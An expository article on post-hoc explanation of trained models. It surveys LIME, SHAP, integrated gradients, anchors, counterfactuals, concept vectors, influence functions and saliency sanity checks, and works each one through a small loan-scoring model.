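# Post-hoc explanation of trained models: validating behaviour, finding edge cases and earning trust

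## What post-hoc explanation is and what it is for

Post-hoc explanation means using a separate method to explain what a trained machine-learning model does. Much of the field of explainable AI (XAI) consists of such methods. People use them to check that a model behaves as intended, to find inputs on which it fails, and to give others grounds for relying on it. The models range from programs that score loan applications to large language models.

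A bank uses a model to estimate a loan applicant's risk of default from their income, debts and payment history, and it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is too high. When one application is refused, four people ask why. The engineer who built the model suspects a bug. The bank's model checker, who examines models independently of the people who build them, wants to know whether the refusal rests on evidence the bank could defend. The loan officer has to decide whether to accept the refusal. The applicant wants to know what went wrong and what to do next.

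These requests are different and can conflict. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role, with a loan application as one of its scenarios. The system's creators want to improve its performance, people who use its output to make decisions want to decide well, and examiners audit it. The person affected by a decision may want to show that it was wrong, which is called contestation, or to change their circumstances to get a better one, which is called recourse. But a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the scoring too well will game it.

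### The parts of an explanation

A post-hoc explanation involves a trained model, one or more inputs, an explanation method, a recipient and a question. The choice of method depends largely on the question. If an applicant asks which facts counted against the application, a natural answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. If the applicant asks what would have had to be different, the answer is a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed input that would have produced a different output. An engineer who wants a rough picture of the whole model might fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. A surrogate can also imitate the model only near one input.

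In each case the explanation approximates a model that is itself an approximation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes this as a chain. There is some real relationship $f$, here between people's finances and whether they repay. Training yields a model $h^*$ that approximates $f$. An explanation method $E$ then yields $g^* = E(h^*)$, which approximates $h^*$. Either approximation can be poor while the other is good, so a bad model can have an accurate explanation and a good model can have a misleading one. An attribution that puts heavy weight on debt is evidence about the bank's model, but not yet about how debt relates to repayment.

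An interpretable model needs no second representation, because a person can read and follow its own structure, such as a short rule list or an additive score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the sparse linear model as an example. Its output is a sum $\sum_{i \in S} c_i \phi_i$ over a small set $S$ of understandable features, and the term $c_i \phi_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ contributed. Size matters as much as form, since nobody can keep thousands of rules in mind. The literature often blurs the line between explaining an opaque model and building a readable one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of readable models, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa.

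Explanations also differ in scope: a local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the model's general pattern of behaviour. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the reasons for a rejected loan as an example of a local explanation, and suggests that global explanations matter more when the aim is scientific understanding or detecting bias. The loan applicant needs a local explanation, but someone checking the model probably needs both kinds, because a model that refuses one applicant for a defensible reason may still refuse many others for bad ones.

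Explanation methods also differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, the investigator can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal values and weights. A post-hoc method can use either kind, because an engineer who probes the internals of a trained neural network is still running a separate analysis after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts several techniques that read a language model's internal activity among the post-hoc methods.

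### Faithful, plausible and informative

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually drives the model's output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Suppose the bank trained one on the notes of past loan officers. For each new refusal, it would produce a fluent note of the kind an officer might write, but nothing would tie that note to the scoring model's calculation. The paper suggests that the worst case may be a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

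Plausibility is easy to measure, since researchers can ask people or compare an explanation with one that people wrote. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe why a complex model produced an output. Researchers instead use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary between tasks or models.

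Even a faithful explanation may be of little use. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a recipient learns from an explanation beyond what the prediction already revealed. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the recipient knows about it. After seeing the prediction for input $x_0$, the recipient can narrow this down to

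$$\mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

where $f$ is the actual model. An explanation narrows it further, to the set $\mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{explain}}$ of those functions that would also have received the same explanation. Ruling out a function or two is not enough. The explanation is informative only if it restricts how the model can behave on other inputs. More exactly, for a random sample of inputs there must be a positive probability that the functions in $\mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{explain}}$ can produce fewer patterns of answers on that sample than those in $\mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{predict}}$.

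Suppose the bank shows the applicant a counterfactual in which the model approves the same application with a higher income. Anyone can confirm that this explanation is faithful by running the model on the altered application. It also rules out every function that would refuse that application. But a recipient who knows nothing about how smoothly the model's output varies can't use this one invented case to rule out any pattern of decisions for the next hundred real applicants.

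Several equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. The bank may have picked one of these models more or less by chance. A faithful explanation of the refusal then describes the model the bank picked, even though another equally accurate model might have approved the loan.

### From expert systems to trained models

Computer programs that explained their own advice date from the 1970s. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections by applying rules its builders had collected from experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's retrospective, traces its explanations to a debugging command that displayed, in code, the rule the program was working on. The group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Later versions had a WHY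 command, which moved up the chain of reasoning towards the program's overall goal, and a HOW command, which moved back down it.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies with a rule that, given the gram stain, shape and oxygen needs already established for the organism, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. When the physician asks HOW it established the gram stain, the program replies that the physician had supplied it.

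MYCIN's explanations were not post-hoc in the present sense, because the program translated the rules it was actually using. This made them faithful by design, but not necessarily useful. The WHY command had one fixed meaning, roughly "why do you want this information?", and *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* notes that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other readings of the question, such as what justified the rule itself. Preece, Harborne and colleagues add in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that the traces of expert systems were often hard for developers to interpret and largely unintelligible to end users.

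The purposes of explanation have changed less than the technology. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe listed four functions of a good explanation: it helps builders examine the program's reasoning when errors arise, assures users that the reasoning is logical, may persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and can educate them. The list already includes debugging and trust, along with persuasion, which is welcome only when the advice is right and is otherwise dangerous.

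A trained neural network has no explicit rules that a person could read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) drew the distinction that much later work starts from, between transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?", which can be asked of the whole model, its individual parts or the training algorithm. Post-hoc interpretability concerns "what else can the model tell me?", and its products include verbal explanations, visualisations and similar examples from the data. Lipton did not regard the division as absolute. He saw an advantage in post-hoc methods because they let people interpret an opaque model without giving up predictive performance. He pointed out that human explanations are also post-hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. He also warned that a method tuned to satisfy its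 audience could produce misleading explanations, just as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Also in 2016, DARPA, the US defence research agency, began a programme that brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026).

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to tell whether an explanation is good. They argued that the need for explanations arises because people specify problems incompletely. For instance, a bank may want a "fair" model for loan approval without being able to write down everything fairness requires. They distinguished three ways of evaluating explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input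 and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains.

Current usage still follows Lipton fairly closely. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines post-hoc interpretability as the ability to learn something about a model or its behaviour after training, using "an additional analytic method", and treats the question, the audience and the context as inputs to the process. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes the practice similarly but objects that the separate mechanism has "no formal connection to the original model". This objection is too broad, because some methods compute their results directly from the model's own weights. It is harder to establish what a recipient can infer from those results.

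### Three goals as testable claims

Research papers seldom state precisely what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined the objective, and although 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 hand-checked answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues want papers to make falsifiable claims tied to a use, and each of the three goals of post-hoc explanation can be stated as such a claim.

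When an explanation is used for validation, the claim is that it shows what the model relies on. The usual worry is that the model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as the highway behind the cars in a set of photographs. Researchers can test the claim by training a model to depend on a chosen signal and checking whether the explanation reveals it. In an auditing game, investigators try to discover a behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in the model. If the explanations look the same with and without the planted behaviour, the claim fails.

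Edge-case search rests on a different claim, that explanations lead people to failures they did not yet know about. An edge case is an input, or a small group of inputs, on which a model behaves unexpectedly although its average performance looks good. A fair test compares the failures people find using explanations with those the same people would have found in the same time without them. A practical advantage of this goal is that a suspected failure is usually easy to confirm, because the engineer can run the model on the input and check the output.

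Explanations are also meant to earn trust by helping people rely on the model when they should. Lipton observed that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model should earn it without any explanation. He also considered a stricter sense, in which it matters which examples the model gets right. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A test therefore has to include both kinds of case and count how often people follow or override the model, because a loan officer can feel more confident without relying on it appropriately.

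The same explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a faithful attribution shows that the applicant's refusal rested mainly on existing debt. The model checker learns what the model relied on in this case. But the attribution does not reveal that the model also misjudges seasonal workers, because nobody has requested an explanation for a seasonal worker's application. It may not help the loan officer either. If the attribution lists debt as the main factor in both sound and mistaken refusals, and this makes the officer more confident in each refusal, the officer will follow more of the mistaken ones.

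Conversely, while searching for counterfactuals, the engineer might find an application that the model approves but would reject if the applicant paid off an old loan. This is valuable to the engineer even if nobody can yet say why it happens, but it doesn't help the applicant who is waiting for a reason. Similarly, Günther and colleagues say that explanations that are not informative in their sense may be no great problem in debugging or exploratory analysis, but are a problem in legal or safety-critical settings, where the recipient expects to draw reliable conclusions from them.

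## How explanations are computed from a trained model

Each method is easier to follow on a loan model small enough to check by hand. The model's two yes/no features are whether the applicant's income is high and whether their debt is low. Its score, between 0 and 1, estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, and the bank approves applicants who score above 0.5. All four combinations of feature values are equally common.

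| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **High income** | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The average score is 0.60, and the bank refuses only applicants with low income and high debt. Income and debt interact, because low debt adds 0.40 to a low-income applicant's score but only 0.20 to a high-income applicant's. Although a model this small doesn't need a post-hoc explanation, the table shows all of it, so it is easy to see which part each method reports for a refused applicant and which part it leaves out.

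### LIME: a linear surrogate near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only black-box access. The investigator first describes the input in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches an image contains, even if the model itself works with something less readable. LIME then makes many altered copies of the input by switching some of these components off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Finally it fits a simple surrogate model to the weighted results. Formally, the explanation of input $x$ is

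$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is a surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $z'$ is the readable description of the altered copy $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used a linear surrogate with at most $K$ words. The output is a short list of components with a coefficient for each.

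For the refused applicant, switching a feature off can mean replacing its value with the other one. Suppose LIME samples all four combinations equally often and halves a sample's weight for each changed feature. The best linear fit then has coefficients of about −0.43 for low income and −0.33 for high debt. It gives the applicant a score of 0.22 instead of the model's 0.20, because no linear surrogate can reproduce the interaction between the features exactly.

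The coefficients depend on the width $\sigma$. With a very large width, all four combinations count equally, and the coefficients become −0.40 and −0.30. With a very small width, the coefficients approach −0.50 and −0.40, which are the exact effects of changing one feature at a time. Both pairs are valid because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

The LIME paper fits the surrogate to probabilities, but Mucsányi and colleagues point out that an engineer could instead fit it to logits, the unbounded scores that many classifiers convert into probabilities. A linear model suits unbounded numbers better, but its coefficients then measure changes in the logit rather than the probability. With equal weights, the loan model's coefficients on the logit scale are about −2.0 and −1.6, which an applicant would find hard to interpret.

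With more than a handful of features, LIME can't try every combination, so it samples them at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. The readable description can also be too limited to express what the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

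### SHAP: dividing a score among the features

Unlike LIME's coefficients, SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and a reference output, usually the model's average output. They are based on the Shapley value, a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of joint work fairly among the participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds.

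This requires a value function, which gives the model's output when only some features are known. A model usually can't run with features missing, so the value function has to fill them in. The widely used interventional version keeps the known features at the applicant's values and averages over the others as they occur in the population:

$$v(J, x) = \mathbb{E}_{X^{(\bar{J})}}\bigl[f(x^{(J)}, X^{(\bar{J})})\bigr],$$

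where $J$ is the set of known features and $\bar{J}$ the rest. The SHAP value of feature $j$, out of $d$ features, is

$$\Phi_j(x) = \sum_{J \subseteq [d] \setminus j} \frac{|J|!\,(d - |J| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup j, x) - v(J, x)\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $j$ becomes known in addition to those in $J$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $J$ come before $j$ if the features become known in random order. So the SHAP value is the change in output when $j$ becomes known, averaged over all possible orders.

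For the refused applicant, four values are enough:

- With nothing known, the value is the average score, 0.60.
- With only low income known, it is the average of 0.20 and 0.60, which is 0.40.
- With only high debt known, it is the average of 0.20 and 0.70, which is 0.45.
- With both known, it is the applicant's own score, 0.20.

There are two possible orders. If income comes first, it moves the value from 0.60 to 0.40, a change of −0.20. If it comes second, it moves the value from 0.45 to 0.20, a change of −0.25. Debt contributes −0.15 when it comes first and −0.20 when it comes second. Hence

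$$\Phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.20 - 0.25) = -0.225, \qquad \Phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.15 - 0.20) = -0.175.$$

The two SHAP values sum to −0.40, the difference between the applicant's prediction of 0.20 and the average of 0.60. They are roughly half the size of the LIME coefficients because LIME compared low income with high income, whereas SHAP compares it with a population in which half the people also have low incomes.

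Some explanations assign each feature a number and add the numbers up. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only such explanations that satisfy three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. With its usual weights, LIME violates at least one of these conditions. The proof is a reason to prefer Shapley values only for someone who wants all three conditions, and it does not determine which value function to use.

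The Shapley formula needs a value for every subset of features, so the work doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids this by sampling subsets and fitting a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. The weights are chosen so that a regression on all the subsets would give the exact Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, a faster algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes the values exactly.

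### Gradients and integrated gradients

If the investigator has white-box access to a neural network, its gradient gives a much cheaper attribution. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes slightly, and training software already computes it. It requires features that can vary continuously, however. One way to extend the loan model is

$$s(a, b) = 0.20 + 0.50a + 0.40b - 0.20ab,$$

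where $a$ runs from 0 for low income to 1 for high income, and $b$ from 0 for high debt to 1 for low debt. This reproduces all four scores. For the refused applicant, at $a = b = 0$, the gradient is 0.50 for income and 0.40 for debt. But a decision tree that gives the same four scores is flat between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For yes/no features, a gradient therefore depends on how the model behaves for applicants who can't exist.

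Flat regions are a problem for continuous features as well. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to choose a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

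$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

These attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. For the refused applicant, with the halfway point $a = b = 0.5$ as the baseline, the average gradient along the line is 0.45 for income and 0.35 for debt. Each feature moves by −0.5, so the attributions are −0.225 and −0.175, the same as the SHAP values.

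Integrated gradients and Shapley values match here because the formula for $s$ is simple. The two methods differ on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ when both features rise from zero, $x_1$ to 1 and $x_2$ to 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A Shapley calculation with the same baseline gives each feature half, because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

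They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies a list of reasonable conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved four corrected versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Each version applies within a defined class of methods, so a user still has to decide whether that class and its conditions suit the question.

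Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared these methods under ordinary settings by training neural networks on synthetic tables whose labels came from known formulas, then checking how well each method's ranking of the features agreed with the formula's. LIME used 1,000 samples for each explanation, integrated gradients used 50 steps from an average baseline, and a version of SHAP for neural networks used 200 background examples. When the formula was linear, the rank correlation was 0.70 for LIME, 0.64 for SHAP and 0.56 for integrated gradients. When the formula multiplied features together, LIME fell to 0.23, behind SHAP at 0.47 and integrated gradients at 0.43. A linear surrogate like LIME's would be expected to do poorly there. Because the rankings were checked against the formulas rather than the trained networks, some of the error may come from what the networks learned.

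### Anchors: a rule that is enough for the decision

Someone who sees LIME's coefficients for one applicant can't tell which other applicants they cover. To make this explicit, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the linear surrogate with an if-then rule. A rule $A$ that holds for input $x$ is an anchor if the model almost always gives the same answer whenever the rule holds:

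$$\text{precision}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\bigr] \geq \tau .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)$ is a distribution of altered inputs that satisfy the rule, $f$ is the model's decision, and the paper sets the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95. A rule's coverage is the probability that it applies to a randomly drawn input. Among rules that are precise enough, the method selects the one with the highest coverage.

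The basic search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it estimates the precision of every candidate rule by running the model on samples, drawing more samples for candidates whose precisions are hard to tell apart. It stops when a rule's precision has reached the required threshold with sufficient statistical confidence.

For the refused applicant, the rule "low income" covers half the population, but the model refuses only half of those people, so the rule's precision is 0.5. The rule "high debt" is no more precise. Only "low income and high debt" reaches the threshold, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, but this anchor just repeats the whole application. An approved applicant with a high income gets a more useful anchor, because "high income" alone has a precision of 1 and covers half the population.

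The paper reports a similar pattern for a model of 400 decision trees trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. One anchor for a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or below. An anchor for a good loan needed two conditions, a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Ribeiro and colleagues note that anchors may be longer for cases near the boundary between two decisions, which are often the cases people most want explained.

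### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that works

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) states the search for a nearby counterfactual as the problem

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $x'$ is now the altered input, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance from the original. The first term pushes the output towards the target, and the second keeps the change small. In practice, the computer solves for $x'$ repeatedly while increasing $\lambda$, until the output is close enough to $y'$. This is training in reverse, because the model's weights stay fixed while the input changes.

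Either of two equally small changes, each to one feature, would reverse the applicant's refusal. Lowering the high debt alone raises the score to 0.60, and raising the low income alone raises it to 0.70. Günther and colleagues note in their formal definition that the closest counterfactual need not be unique, so a bank that reports only one has chosen for the applicant. The 2017 paper recommends offering several different counterfactuals, which the search can find by starting from different random points.

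A feature can affect a prediction even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The applicant who hears only about debt learns nothing about income, although income has the larger effect. The same paper makes this point about race, using a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while none of those for white students did, although the model was the same for both groups.

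Searching for a counterfactual is almost the same problem as finding an adversarial perturbation in computer security. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an image, barely visible to a person, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The altered image is usually unlike any real photograph. Closeness alone is not enough for a counterfactual, because one that is close to a real loan application can similarly describe an applicant who could not exist.

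### Concepts and training examples

The methods so far describe the model through its input features. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feature attribution from two other kinds of post-hoc explanation, one based on concepts and the other on training examples.

Concepts help when the features mean little to a person, as single pixels do. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped objects, along with a set of random photographs. The method runs both sets through a trained neural network, records the internal values at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards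 the examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept for input $x$ is then

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr) \cdot v_C ,$$

where $f_l(x)$ stands for the values at layer $l$ and $h_{l,k}$ computes the class's logit from them. A positive number means that a small step towards "striped" makes the network lean further towards, say, "zebra". The final result, the TCAV score, is the fraction of inputs in the class for which the number is positive.

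The loan model has no internal layer, but its two inputs can stand in for one. An engineer could define "comfortable finances" by examples with high income and low debt, and use everyone else as the contrast. The vector then points equally towards higher income and lower debt. A small step in that direction raises the score $s$ for every applicant, so the TCAV score for approval is 1. It would still be 1 if the effect were a hundred times smaller, because it depends only on the sign of each applicant's change in $s$.

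Even a random set of photographs produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The user still has to think of the concepts to test.

Ranking training examples by influence explains an output by the data behind it. The direct approach would be to remove one training example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but this is too slow to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. It begins with how the trained weights $\hat\theta$ would shift if example $i$ counted slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon_i$:

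$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon_i} = -H^{-1} g_i .$$

$g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on example $i$ with respect to the weights. The matrix $H$ is the average of the second derivatives of the loss over all training examples, and describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. A second step converts the shift in weights into a change in the output being explained. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

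Suppose the bank trained its model on 400 past borrowers, 100 of each kind, and each applicant's score is the share of borrowers of the same kind who repaid. Of the 100 with low income and high debt, 20 repaid and 80 defaulted. Removing one defaulter would raise the applicant's score by about 0.002, and removing one who repaid would lower it by about 0.008. The defaulters therefore have positive influence on the refusal, those who repaid have negative influence, and the other 300 borrowers have none. Each borrower who repaid has four times as much influence as each defaulter, because a quarter as many repaid as defaulted.

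Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that these estimates work well for one example at a time but can fail for groups. Adding up the individual estimates suggests that removing all 80 defaulters would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.36, but retraining on the remaining 20 borrowers would raise it to 1. Basu and colleagues' correction, which also accounts for how the effects of removal combine, matched retraining more closely in linear models. The mathematical assumptions behind the basic method also do not hold for neural networks, although Koh and Liang found that the approximation could still be useful.

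### Choices that change the answer

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) organises attribution methods by five choices that users rarely see: the value function, the baseline or reference, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule some methods use to pass a score backwards through a network's layers. Its central claim is that every feature attribution depends on such assumptions.

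The choice of baseline can completely change the explanation. The table below gives Shapley values for the same refused applicant and model, computed against different baselines.

| Compared with | Reference score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, on average | 0.60 | −0.225 | −0.175 |
| Approved applicants, on average | 0.733 | −0.300 | −0.233 |
| High income, low debt | 0.90 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
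| High income, high debt | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 |

The first and last rows both explain a drop from 0.60 to 0.20. In the first, income accounts for more of the drop. In the last, it accounts for none, because the applicant and the comparison case have the same income. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different cases. Integrated gradients depend on the baseline in the same way. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the network responded to the darkness.

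Correlated features raise a harder problem. Suppose every low-income applicant had high debt and every high-income applicant had low debt, with the two groups equally common. The average score would be 0.55. The interventional value function would still use the scores of 0.60 and 0.70, which belong to combinations of income and debt that no longer occur, and would give −0.20 for income and −0.15 for debt. A conditional value function instead averages only over people who share the applicant's known features. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so each gets −0.175.

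Suppose a second model ignores debt and gives 0.20 for low income and 0.90 for high income. Its output matches the first model's for every real applicant. The interventional values become −0.35 for income and zero for debt, reflecting the fact that the model doesn't use debt. The conditional values stay at −0.175 each. An engineer looking for a bug would probably want the interventional values, but computing them requires running the model on combinations of income and debt that never occur, where nobody has checked its behaviour.

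Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland argue against it in risk management because it relies on implausible inputs. The name "SHAP" can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then proposed computing them as if the features were independent, which gives the interventional version. TreeSHAP offers a form of each.

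The sampling distribution has a similar effect on anchors. Suppose that half of all applicants have high debt, but 96% of those with low incomes do. If precision is the share of actual low-income applicants whom the model refuses, the rule "low income" scores 0.96 and is an anchor by itself. But Ribeiro and colleagues, in their experiments on tabular data, fixed the features in the rule and drew the rest of the row from the whole dataset. Only half of the sampled applicants would then have high debt, so the rule would score 0.5 and fail.

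For counterfactuals, the crucial choice is the distance measure. The 2017 paper suggests adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

This distance favours changes to a few features, and to features that vary widely between people. In the loan model both features vary equally, so the two counterfactuals tie. If the bank counted a rise in income as twice as difficult as a reduction in debt, only the debt counterfactual would remain. The suggested formula also fails for many yes/no features. If 70% of applicants had low incomes, the median absolute deviation of income would be zero, and calculating the distance would mean dividing by zero. If the bank wanted a safety margin and set the target to at least 0.65, lowering the debt would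 no longer be enough.

Two methods can therefore give different numbers without either being wrong. Before a disagreement is treated as evidence about the model, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output, group the features the same way and use the same comparison, and then estimating how much of the difference is sampling error. LIME's −0.43 for income and SHAP's −0.225 fail the comparison check because LIME compares the applicant with someone on a high income, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant.

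## What an explanation does and does not show about a model

The loan applicant who reads that high debt lowered their score by 0.175 will probably infer something further, perhaps that paying off debt would raise their score or that other people with high debt face the same penalty. These are claims about the model's behaviour on other inputs, and even a correctly computed explanation may not support them.

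### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

An explanation can't show anything about a model unless it depends on that model, and some popular methods turned out to be doubtful on this point. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that produce saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. In one test, they compared the maps for a trained network with those for an untrained network of the same design, whose weights were random. In another, they retrained the network on the same images with shuffled labels. If such different networks produce the same map, it can't show what the properly trained one learned. They also showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained model, produces pictures that resemble saliency maps.

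*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced maps that looked very similar whether the network had been trained on real or random labels. Maps that looked alike sometimes differed on numerical measures, so part of the problem is that viewers can't see some of the differences.

The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test. Failure on one dataset is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but not enough to reject it. Passing proves little, because an "explanation" that only repeated the model's output would pass too.

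### What an explanation rules out

The definition of informativeness by Günther and colleagues sets a higher standard. It compares the functions that fit the prediction, $\mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{predict}}$, with those that also fit the explanation, $\mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{explain}}$. An explanation is uninformative if, for every sample size $n$,

$$\Pr_{S \sim P^n}\left(\mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{explain}}|_S = \mathcal{F}^{x_0}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) = 1 .$$

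Here $S$ is a random sample of $n$ inputs from the distribution $P$, and $|_S$ means that we consider only the functions' answers on that sample. In words, every pattern of answers that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

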